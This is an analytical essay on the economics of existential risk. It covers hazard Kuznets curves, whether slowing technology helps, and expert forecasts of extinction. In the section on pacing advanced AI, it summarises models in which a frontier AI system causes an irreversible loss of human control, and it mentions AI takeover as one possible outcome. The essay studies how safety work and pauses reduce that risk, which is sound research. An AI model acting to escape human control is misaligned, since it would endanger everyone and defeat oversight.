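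The planner ends up making enormous sacrifices even with a discount rate of 2% a year, which makes welfare a century from now count for about a seventh as much as welfare today. This partly answers Thorstad's doubt that impatient people would give up a lot for the far future. In the model, they become careful because they are rich and have more to lose.

The planner spends nothing on safety until a particular date, which is unrealistic. Governments already spend something on preventing catastrophes, although the hazard has arguably been rising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and attribute it to the shape of their hazard formula, in which even the first unit of safety spending has only a limited effect. In an appendix, they change the formula so that the first unit is extremely effective. The planner then spends a little from the start, and the hazard rises and falls smoothly,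 but the long-run rates of change stay the same.

### Why survival requires gamma above 1

After the switch, the planner keeps costs and benefits equal, which means that

λ = C^(1−γ)/(β·V)

How the hazard behaves in the long run depends on whether γ is above or below 1. If it is above 1, welfare has a ceiling. With γ at 1.5, for example, u(C) cannot exceed 2, however rich people become. V then also has a ceiling, so it levels off, while C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking as consumption grows. The hazard therefore falls exponentially and the cumulative hazard is finite, which means humanity has some chance of lasting for ever.

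If γ is below 1, welfare can grow without limit. A richer society has more to lose, but it also gains more from each extra 1% of consumption. In the long run the potential loss and the gain grow at the same rate, so the planner keeps accepting a constant hazard. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. This is too slow to leave any chance of surviving forever, because the cumulative hazard still grows without limit, as it does when the risk in each century is 20% divided by the century's number.

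The formulas give the following results if technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 2%, α is 1 and β is 2:

| Gamma | Hazard rate in the long run | Any chance of surviving for ever? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year, or 39% a century | No |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | No |
| 1.01 | Falls by 0.01% a year | Yes |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% a year | Yes |
| 2 | Falls by 0.67% a year | Yes |
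| 3 | Falls by 1% a year | Yes |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate of gamma from macroeconomics, and cite several empirical studies that support a value above 1. The economist Charles Jones found almost the same threshold in 2016, using a model in which each new technology is a round of Russian roulette. If gamma were only slightly above the threshold, the hazard would fall very slowly, taking about 7,000 years to halve at a gamma of 1.01.

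A high gamma is also not enough by itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a hazard equal to A·x, where α and β are both 1. People then cannot use extra technology to become safer without cutting their consumption, and humanity has no chance of surviving forever even if gamma is above 1.

### A simulated rise and fall

In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate what the curve might look like. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so the present is year 75. They use the same values as the table above, with gamma at 1.5. They take today's hazard, about 0.1% a year, from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change.

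The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving for ever, counting from today, is about 65%. Neither number is a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values partly so that the decline would begin around year 100 and show up clearly on a graph.

Solving the model with their values gives this path:

| Years from now | Hazard rate per year | Potential consumption (today = 1) | Actual consumption | Share given up for safety |
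|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 25 | 0.18% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.16% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 7.4 | 2.9 | 61% |
| 200 | 0.08% | 55 | 6.3 | 89% |
| 300 | 0.05% | 403 | 14 | 97% |

The hazard falls much more slowly than the phrase "time of perils" suggests. It is still slightly higher a century from now than today, and it drops below today's level only after about 130 years. In the long run it falls by 0.4% a year, a rate at which it takes more than 170 years to halve.

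Most of the danger therefore lies beyond the next hundred years:

| Period | Cumulative hazard | Share of the remaining total |
|---|---|---|
| Next 100 years | 0.15 | 34% |
| 100 to 200 years from now | 0.10 | 23% |
| 200 to 300 years from now | 0.06 | 15% |
| All later time | 0.12 | 28% |

The earlier example of a 20% risk that halves every century has the same 65% chance of survival, but 20 of its 35 percentage points of total risk fall in the first century, compared with fewer than 14 on the Kuznets curve. Evidence for a Kuznets curve would therefore not support the claim that this century carries most of the risk.

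A different value of γ or a more effective kind of safety spending could make the decline steeper. In another version of the model, people protect each dangerous activity with several independent safeguards, and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. Each added safeguard multiplies the danger by a fraction, so large reductions cost less. The hazard then falls by g(γ − 1) a year in the long run, or 1% with these values.

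### A sacrifice that keeps growing

The planner has to keep giving up a larger share of what technology could provide, rather than make one large sacrifice. In the long run, x falls by 1.2% a year, while technology grows by 2% and consumption by 0.8%. After 300 years, people consume 14 times as much as they do today, but they could consume about 30 times more than that if they accepted the danger.

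The hazard would start rising again if the share stopped growing. Suppose that a century from now people held the share at 61%. Technology would keep adding to the danger by 2% a year, and within 20 years the hazard would be back above its earlier peak. In this model, the hazard stays low after the peak only if each generation gives up a larger share than the one before. Hardly anyone has tried to show that real societies would do this for centuries.

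Safety might be much cheaper than the simulation assumes. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least a twentieth. That sum is less than a thousandth of what the world consumes in ten years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this estimate implies a β of at least 87, compared with 2 in the simulation. If β stayed at 87, the hazard would fall by about 1% a year in the long run, and x would need to fall by only about 0.03% a year.

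But β might not stay that high. Governments have barely started spending on some of these dangers, so the first measures may be exceptionally good value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the estimate only to show that safety spending currently has diminishing returns, and say it cannot show whether β is constant.

### Does consumption or technology drive the risk?

Aschenbrenner presented the first model of this kind alone, in a 2019 draft and a 2020 working paper. In the model, consumption goods raise the hazard and safety goods lower it. Researchers can improve the technology for making either kind of good, and total research grows with the population. As people become richer, they move workers and scientists from consumption to safety.

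*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) groups Aschenbrenner's model with Jones's because in both, an increasingly wealthy society will "pivot to safety" and accept slower growth. Aschenbrenner's differs in that a larger economy can be more dangerous than a smaller one that divides its efforts the same way. When it is, growth has to shift people into safety work fast enough to offset the risk it adds.

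Thorstad's main objection is to this model's assumption that consumption drives existential risk. According to *Summary*, he thinks the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. A society could therefore cut its consumption a lot without reducing those risks. For example, releasing an engineered pathogen might take one laboratory and a tiny part of the world's output, and that laboratory would be no less dangerous if people gave up half of their cars and holidays.

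The older assumption has some basis. Knowing how to build a nuclear weapon does no harm until somebody builds one, and building things uses resources. But the assumption fits climate change better than engineered disease, and Ord estimates that most of the risk comes from dangers such as engineered disease and misaligned AI.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model escapes this criticism. In it, technology enters the hazard formula directly and raises the hazard even if people consume the same share of what they could consume. They also consider risk from the act of developing technology, as in Bostrom's urn. If technology grows at a constant rate, the curve keeps its shape as long as β exceeds the sum of the exponents on the level and the pace of technology.

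They are right that the formula no longer makes consumption the only source of danger. But I think part of Thorstad's worry still applies, because assuming that β is greater than α guarantees that people can always reduce technological risk by giving up enough consumption.

If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling technology while keeping consumption constant halves the hazard. If α is 2 and β is 1.5, the same change raises the hazard by about 41%, even though people put the whole gain into safety. Nobody has shown which pair of values is closer to the truth for pathogens or AI. The newer model therefore describes what would happen if restraint could keep up with technology, but a pessimist can still doubt that it could.

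### A world without a planner

Thorstad also objects that the model assumes people divide their resources optimally between consumption and safety. Safety from extinction is a public good, because a country that pays for it protects everyone else too. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the expense to others, and the world spends too little on it.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the world consists of 20 equal countries, each of which causes a twentieth of the hazard. Each chooses its own x, and counts only the harm that a catastrophe would do to its own people. With the values from the simulation, the result is much worse than under a single planner:

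| | One planner | Twenty separate countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifices begin | 25 years from now | About 135 years from now |
| Peak hazard rate | 0.18% a year | 1.6% a year |
| Chance of surviving for ever | 65% | About 2% |

The hazard still follows a Kuznets curve in the divided world, rising and then falling, because its countries also become rich enough to care about safety. But the curve is much less reassuring there, because the countries undersupply safety and wait another century before acting. Technology grows ninefold in that time, and humanity has roughly an even chance of having destroyed itself by the end of it.

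Rivalry between countries could be worse than neglect of safety. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post in which Aschenbrenner shared his 2019 draft, Shulman objected that a shortage of consumption is not the main reason people take these risks. Rival countries could keep paying for dangerous weapons however rich they became. Unlike the countries in the 20-country example, which all want less danger, countries in an arms race each want more weapons, and extra wealth helps pay for them.

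Other economists have reached compatible conclusions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. They find that the balance between speed and safety depends on market structure, available resources and institutions, so technical difficulty alone does not determine the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restates Aschenbrenner's curve but adds that a lack of coordination could prevent the decline. In its own simulations, the hazard rises with consumption and never falls, although in one it stays below a fixed limit.

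Even a world government that wanted to follow the planner's policy would need information that nobody has. The planner knows the exact hazard rate and how much each sacrifice will reduce it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of AI safety research reduces the hazard. A government would start too late if it underestimated the hazard, and could stop too soon if it overestimated what its spending achieved.

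Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their results depend on good policy. They cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that the world's present response is far from optimal, even for people who discount the future at conventional rates. They reply that policy does not have to be optimal today, as long as governments eventually weigh consumption against safety correctly. This is a reasonable reply to an objection based only on present neglect, but it is less convincing if the world neglects the risk because it is divided into rival states, since growth does nothing in their model to end that division.

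### The revised paper

In a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, dated 23 December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the Kuznets curve a smaller role, as one of two ways in which technological development can indirectly lower existential risk. The other is that faster development brings technological solutions sooner, even if no one becomes more willing to pay for safety.

The headline result is also different. They argue that once some dangerous technology exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Much of the earlier literature, they write, treats a world without technological progress as perfectly safe, so any growth has to be weighed against the danger it brings. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, they answer that stagnation is safe "only if the current technology state poses no such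 risks".

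## Would slowing technology give protection time to catch up?

Slowing research could help if researchers create dangers faster than anyone can build defences. But it would also prolong exposure to existing dangers, and it might delay defences too. Which effect is larger depends on whether the danger comes from the level of technology or from the act of inventing, and on whether protection would keep improving while technology advanced more slowly.

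### Danger that depends on the level of technology

In the simplest model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, and people pass through every level in order. The hazard rises if pathogens become easy to engineer, and falls if vaccines become quick to make. This model leaves out the planner whose choices produce the Kuznets curve.

The cumulative hazard is then a sum over levels of technology instead of over years:

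H = ∫ λ(A)·(1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress, so 1/Ȧ is the time people spend at each level of technology. Suppose a dangerous stage has a hazard of 0.2% a year. It adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard if people take 50 years to get through it, but only 0.05 if they take 25. Faster progress may bring the dangerous stage forward, but in this model it cannot raise the cumulative hazard.

Stopping technological development is the worst choice, because the hazard would then stay at its present level forever, making an eventual catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard was perhaps much lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again. If the world were set back like this enough times, a catastrophe would presumably happen.

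Very slow growth can be as bad for humanity's survival as none. In the version with a planner, given the simulation's values, technology must grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of lasting forever. If technology grew only in proportion to time, people would still get richer without limit, but they would become safer too slowly.

The gain from going faster is small, though. In that same version, leaping today to the technology of ten years from now raises the chance of surviving for ever by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65%. The leap skips ten years with a hazard of a little over 0.1% each, which lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.011 and so multiplies the chance of survival by 1.011.

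It also matters when the "certain" catastrophe would come. If technology stopped today and the hazard stayed at the simulation's present level, humanity would last more than 900 years on average. Compare its prospects with those on the simulated Kuznets curve:

| Chance of surviving | Technology stops today | Technology keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 86% |
| 200 years | 81% | 78% |
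| 300 years | 72% | 73% |
| 1,000 years | 34% | 65% |
| For ever | 0 | 65% |

Stopping is the safer choice for nearly three centuries, so someone who cared mainly about the next few generations could prefer it even while accepting the whole model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also point out that if γ is below 1, catastrophe is certain anyway, but stopping early, at a low hazard, could make civilisation last much longer.

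### Protection that improves on its own clock

The argument for speed assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. In a counterexample from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is A·x, where A is technology and x falls over time as policies and tools make the world safer, however fast A advances. If x falls as 1/(1 + t)² and A grows as (1 + t)^k, the cumulative hazard is 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1 and infinite otherwise.

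| Growth of the risky technology | Cumulative hazard | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 1 | 37% |
| Slow (k = 0.5) | 2 | 14% |
| Faster (k = 0.9) | 10 | 0.005% |
| Fastest (k = 1.5) | Infinite | 0 |

In this case, going from slow growth to the fastest growth lowers the chance of survival from 14% to zero. Stopping is the best choice because protection keeps improving while the risky technology does not advance. Anyone who wants to slow a technology to improve long-term survival therefore needs to explain what will get better in the meantime.

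In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy imagines a philanthropist whose grants make scientific institutions more effective. One result is that terrorists can engineer deadly viruses sooner. AI companies, which work mostly outside academic science, may be on course to develop technology that would stop such attacks. The grants would then bring forward the weapon but not the defence, unless they also sped up those companies.

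Suppose terrorists can make these viruses from 2035 and complete protection arrives in 2055. Slowing science by five years would shorten the dangerous period from 20 years to 15 if it delayed only the viruses. If it delayed both, the period would still last 20 years. If it delayed only the protection, the period would last 25.

Slowing science would also give up large gains in income and health. Clancy's preferred estimate is that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. He compares these benefits with the harm from a time of perils, which in his model begins with a sudden jump in the yearly risk of biological catastrophe. If nothing could end civilisation, faster science would be worthwhile as long as the new dangers added less than about 0.15 percentage points to yearly mortality, or around 12 million extra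 deaths a year at the present world population.

The forecasts Clancy uses are well below that level. They come from specialists and from superforecasters, people with a strong record at short-term prediction. He also considers two extreme cases, one in which the perils begin at once unless science pauses immediately, and one in which it is already too late to prevent them. His conclusion about mortality holds under different assumptions about when the perils begin.

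Extinction makes the answer much less clear. Clancy calculates a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high from the specialists' forecasts as from the superforecasters'. With the specialists' figures, one version of his model counts against accelerating science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, that threshold would be roughly 14,000 years, all else equal.

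Someone who expects humanity to last for millions of years could therefore oppose faster science under either forecast. But the case for opposing it would weaken if faster science also ended the time of perils sooner, as Clancy thinks it might.

### Danger that comes from making discoveries

The risks discussed so far come from having a technology, but the danger could instead come from developing it, which is called a transition risk. In Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, each advance is like one pull of a trigger, so the total risk depends on how many advances are made, not how quickly. If 50 discoveries lie ahead and each carries a 1% risk, the chance of surviving them all is about 61%, whether they take 50 years or 500. Stopping after 20 discoveries would raise that chance to about 82%.

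Slowing technology achieves nothing in this model unless progress eventually stops. Jones finds that a planner should stop at some finite level of technology if γ is above 1.

Slowing technology would help if faster progress made each discovery more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this with an exponent ζ (zeta) on the speed of progress. Without any policy response, the cumulative hazard from a given set of discoveries is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. Jones's model is the case where ζ is 1, so speed has no effect on this hazard. If ζ is 2, making the same discoveries twice as fast doubles the cumulative hazard. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the hazard by 29%.

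Which value is realistic is not obvious. Researchers who rush may have no time to learn from one dangerous experiment before they start another. But some protection covers many experiments at once. A city that tests its sewage for new pathogens gets a warning about accidents at any laboratory, although each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment.

If a planner is already making sacrifices for safety, faster discovery can lower total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because the planner becomes more cautious in response. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula overstates the extent to which protection can cover several experiments at once, and they expect that speed would not have this advantage in other plausible models.

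Even if the speed of progress has no effect on whether humanity survives, it can change how long humanity has before a catastrophe. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* considers a burst of progress that puts every part of civilisation a year ahead of where it would have been. People skip a year at today's quality of life, and what they get in return depends on what eventually ends humanity.

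If the end has a fixed date, such as the death of the Sun, people gain an extra year at the end, when life may be much better. If progress leads to the end, for example through an invention that soon destroys everyone who discovers it, the end also comes a year sooner, so people lose a year and gain nothing in return.

Suppose the last years are ten times as good as the present ones. Advancing progress by a year then gains nine present-day years' worth of value if the end date is fixed, and loses one if the end comes a year sooner. Advancing progress is worth doing on average if the chance of a fixed date is above 10%. Ord considers this a promising way to defend progress, but he does not estimate the chance. He also says he is not arguing that progress is bad.

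His distinction is close to the one between state and transition risk. With a transition risk, advancing progress by a year moves the survival curve a year earlier, so the same catastrophes come sooner. With a state risk, it moves the hazard curve earlier, so people skip a year of hazard. This explains why Ord can doubt the value of advancing progress while Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly welcome it. They assume different kinds of danger. They also measure different things, since a catastrophe that comes a year sooner does not change the chance of surviving for ever.

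Ord suggests that it may be better to advance some kinds of progress relative to others, which he calls differential progress. If advancing everything together is harmful but advancing some parts is good, then advancing only the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. He thinks this could be a reason to prioritise moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay science and technology.

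The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could slow dangerous technologies. In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, he argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and that attempts to keep military science secret work for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a delay of a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

### Pacing advanced AI

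With advanced AI, people could try to make protection advance faster than the danger. AI companies need large amounts of computing power, and they can move it from making their systems more capable to making them safer. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that slowing the growth of capabilities could gain a year or two for safety work. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed several ways to do this, including a limit on the existential risk each company may cause per month.

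Gan models such proposals for a single AI company. It starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. The hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the company's best system. The first term, h(F), is the state risk of running a system that capable. The second, k(F)·Ḟ, is the transition risk, which depends on how much capability the company adds. S is a stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both kinds of risk, and in the main version of the model it goes on doing so for every later system.

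At full speed, development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, it could halve the hazard in 2.9 months. Gan considers limiting the total hazard to about 0.05 a month. Without safety knowledge, the final system's state risk would be 57 times that limit. To meet the limit, the company would need to halve the hazard about 5.8 times, which would take at least 17 months.

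One policy that stays within this limit is to build protection first. For a year, the company puts everything into safety research and its capabilities stand still. It then follows its original development path, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so keeping up that pace takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research.

If the productivity of safety research matches Gan's central figure, the risk of catastrophe under this policy is 2%. If productivity is 69% of that figure, the lowest level at which the policy stays within the limit, the risk is 8%. Customers would receive no service until the thirtieth month and would lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years.

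All these numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's assumptions, not from measurements. The 18 months and the 75% are the Project's figures. The 2.9 months comes partly from the Project's judgement that a system of independent safety checks would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats those checks as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be for such a pause to reduce the risk that much. The model therefore can't be evidence that delay works, because it starts from a guess about how well delay works. It is more useful for showing what would follow if that guess were right or wrong.

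If safety research achieved nothing, a steady limit on capability research would increase the risk. In Gan's example, the limit stretches development from 18 to 30 months and raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous system. Another rule, which makes the company do its research with AI models 21 months out of date, raises the risk by 16.8 points because most of the delay comes near the end, when the systems are most dangerous.

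An early pause could still help, even if safety research were useless. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the company accumulates computing power while it waits and then gets through the dangerous later stages faster. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on ζ being 1. If rushing made each step more dangerous, the company's rapid catch-up could cancel the gain.

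The company could also increase protection without slowing capability research, by moving computing power from customers to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that this could reduce the risk from 75% to 51% if most of the extra safety work came early. Customers would lose about two months' worth of services. If the risk started at 25%, it would fall to 14%. For the same loss of services, the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research would reduce the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

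These models assume that the company obeys the rules and that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research, which is hard in practice. They represent a competitor only as a fixed 12-month limit on the delay. If slowing one company let a less careful one take the lead, the calculation would also have to include the risk from that competitor's systems.

### The cost of waiting to people alive today

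Delay can be good for humanity's long-term survival and bad for people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will die of old age or illness if nothing changes.

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy rises as long as

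(1 − x)·1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same reasoning would allow a risk of up to 33%.

If waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay depends on how fast safety improves. Bostrom finds that very fast progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes small, and so does very slow progress because waiting gains little. The longest delays make sense at rates in between. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

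An invented example shows how the best launch date depends on whose interests count. Suppose that launching today carries a 10% risk of extinction, that safety research cuts this risk by a tenth each year, and that other dangers pose a 0.1% existential risk each year until a successful launch removes them. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if the launch happens about 22 years from now. For a person of average age today, however, launching immediately is best, given Bostrom's life expectancies.

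| | Launch now | Launch in 22 years |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's chance of survival | 90% | 97% |
| Life expectancy of someone alive today | 1,260 years | About 820 years |

The two answers differ because waiting exposes humanity to a hazard of 0.1% a year, but each person to a yearly chance of death of about 2.5%. Bostrom leaves what is best for all future generations to later work. His results therefore do not show that a fast launch minimises existential risk, and they would be very different if nothing could extend life by more than a few years.

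### When a month's delay lowers the total risk

Gan gives a simple condition for when a short delay makes catastrophe less likely overall. It applies if development afterwards continues exactly as it would have done, only later. Let w be the hazard per month of standing still, R the cumulative hazard still to come, and m the fraction by which a month of safety work reduces all later hazard. The delay adds w to the total and removes m × R, so it lowers the risk if

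m × R > w

Transition risk counts towards R but not w, because nobody takes a new step during a pause. A delay can therefore be worthwhile under Jones's model too, but only if people use the time to make later steps safer.

At the start of Gan's scenario, R is 1.386 and w is only 0.002. A month of safety research at the usual level cuts later hazard by a little over 8%, so a one-month delay then would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. After about month 16, the same delay would raise the risk, because the existing system is by then dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

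A pause sometimes reduces risk more if it starts later. If stronger AI made safety research three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learned at the start became useless for later systems, the best 12-month pause would begin around month 9. It would leave a 27% risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

The condition also applies outside AI. On the Kuznets curve that Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate, the hazard is now about 0.0011 a year and the cumulative future hazard is about 0.43. A one-year halt to technological progress would therefore lower the total risk if it gave people time to cut all later hazard by more than about 0.25%. This threshold is low because most of the danger on that curve lies in the future.

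If most of the danger came early, a delay would have to achieve much more to reduce total risk. With the same hazard today but only 0.02 still to come, a year's halt would have to cut later hazard by more than 5%. If the halt also stopped protective research, m would be zero and waiting would only add to the danger.

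## What do forecasts and past experience say about when the risk is greatest?

A delay lowers the total risk only if enough danger still lies ahead. How much remains cannot be determined from models alone, so the evidence has to come from forecasts and from humanity's record of surviving earlier dangers. That record is long enough to give a firm number only for natural risk.

### The natural background rate

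Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the length of time humans have survived to estimate an upper bound on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including undiscovered ones. If the yearly hazard μ is constant, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt), so a high μ would make humanity's survival to date very unlikely.

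*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction from natural causes had been one in 87,000 a year, the species would have had a 10% chance of surviving that long. At one in 14,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are therefore fairly confident that the natural risk is below one in 87,000 a year and almost certain that it is below one in 14,000.

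The lower figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, one in 870,000, comes from the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared. It uses the weaker standard, under which the genus would have had a 10% chance of surviving that long. The stricter standard, a one-in-a-million chance of survival, gives one in 140,000 for the same period. The longer record is less direct evidence about *Homo sapiens*, because the genus survived while some of its species died out.

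Only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can study its own record, so that record might look long however high the hazard was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this objection by treating the arrival of science as a chance event. Even if that event would normally take billions of years, the upper limits on the hazard rise by less than a factor of two. This is because, if the hazard were very high, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, and so have short records.

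The record would be nearly worthless only if science always took about 190,000 years or more to appear. This seems implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, long before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

Extinction rates for other species are similar. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a risk of about one in 560,000 a year for each species. That is well below the limits from the 200,000-year record but slightly above the tightest limit, one in 870,000, so that limit is probably not very precise.

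None of this applies to new technologies, because the method works only for dangers that were at least as great for our ancestors as they are for us. The record since 1945 is much shorter, at 81 years. By the weaker standard, it rules out only an average hazard above 2.8% a year, or 94% per century, which is far higher than even Ord's estimate.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to show how easily a man-made danger could exceed their upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural causes, which is one in 14,000 per year. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If we assume, purely for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk that year was at least one in 3,000, more than four times the natural limit.

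If people eliminated every danger of their own making, only the natural risk of extinction would remain. That risk would be at most about 0.01% per century, if the upper bound of one in 870,000 per year is correct.

### Ord's estimates for this century and afterwards

Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk covers roughly the period from 2020 to 2120. In an interview with Oxford Alumni, *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he called this "a very appreciable chance that this is the end". Spread evenly over the century, that is a risk of about 0.18% a year, about 1,600 times the tightest upper limit on natural risk. AI accounts for 10 percentage points of the total and engineered pandemics for about 3. The estimate allows for the precautions he expects people to take, and he thinks the risk would be about twice as high without them.

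In *The Precipice*, Ord also guesses that humanity has about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential. About a third of all the risk therefore falls in the first hundred years. If humanity reached 2120 without an existential catastrophe, it would still face a 40% risk after that. Some discussions of the book instead assume a one in six risk for all later time, which would put about half of the total in the first century.

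So even Ord does not expect most of the risk to fall in this century, which fits his view that the period of danger will last a few centuries. His figures still imply that the risk declines, because a constant risk of one in six per century would add up to 40% in less than three centuries.

But the figures are too rough to support fine distinctions. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude", which is the same for a third and a half.

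### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to predict existential and other large risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the participants debated 59 questions. They first made their own forecasts, then experts discussed theirs with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters. Later, the organisers encouraged the two groups to persuade each other.

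A prize can't reward a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect it. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say.

The tournament counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than 10% of people within five years as a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gives a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gives 1%. A summary by Hadshar and the institute adds forecasts for earlier dates:

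| Median forecast | By end of 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from natural causes, superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |

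The tournament's extinction estimates are lower than Ord's estimates of existential risk, but Ord's also include outcomes that the tournament does not count as extinction, such as a permanent tyranny or an AI takeover that left millions of people alive.

The percentages rise from left to right because each includes the one before, so they do not show directly when the danger is greatest. To find that, we can turn each forecast p into a cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − p), subtract the figure for the previous date and divide by the years between. For example, the superforecasters' cumulative hazard from any cause is 0.0030 by 2050 and 0.0101 by 2100. The difference over 50 years is about 141 in a million per year. The rest of the table works out as follows:

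| Average hazard per million per year | Nov 2022 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause, superforecasters | 12 | 145 | 141 |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 24 | 543 | 388 |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.1 | 15 | 70 |
| Extinction from natural causes, superforecasters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause, superforecasters | 1,045 | 1,536 | 1,112 |

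The forecasts do not show risk concentrated early in the century. The superforecasters expected the hazard of extinction to be about 12 times as high in the 2030s and 2040s as before 2030, and then to stay level. The AI experts expected the hazard from AI to peak between 2031 and 2050 and then fall by a little over a quarter. About 64% of the cumulative hazard they forecast comes after 2050, the same share as if the hazard were constant, because 64% of the period is after 2050.

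These averages could hide a sharper peak. The last column would look the same if the AI experts expected a very dangerous 2050s followed by near-perfect safety. The medians for different dates may also come from different people, so subtracting them may not describe anyone's view. The first column is especially unreliable because AI experts' individual forecasts of extinction from AI by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

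### How much the forecasts can be trusted

The forecasts are better evidence than a quick survey because people spent months on them and had to write down their reasons. But the two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 still differed by a factor of six, and few people changed their minds after four months of argument.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions whose answers would come too late for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

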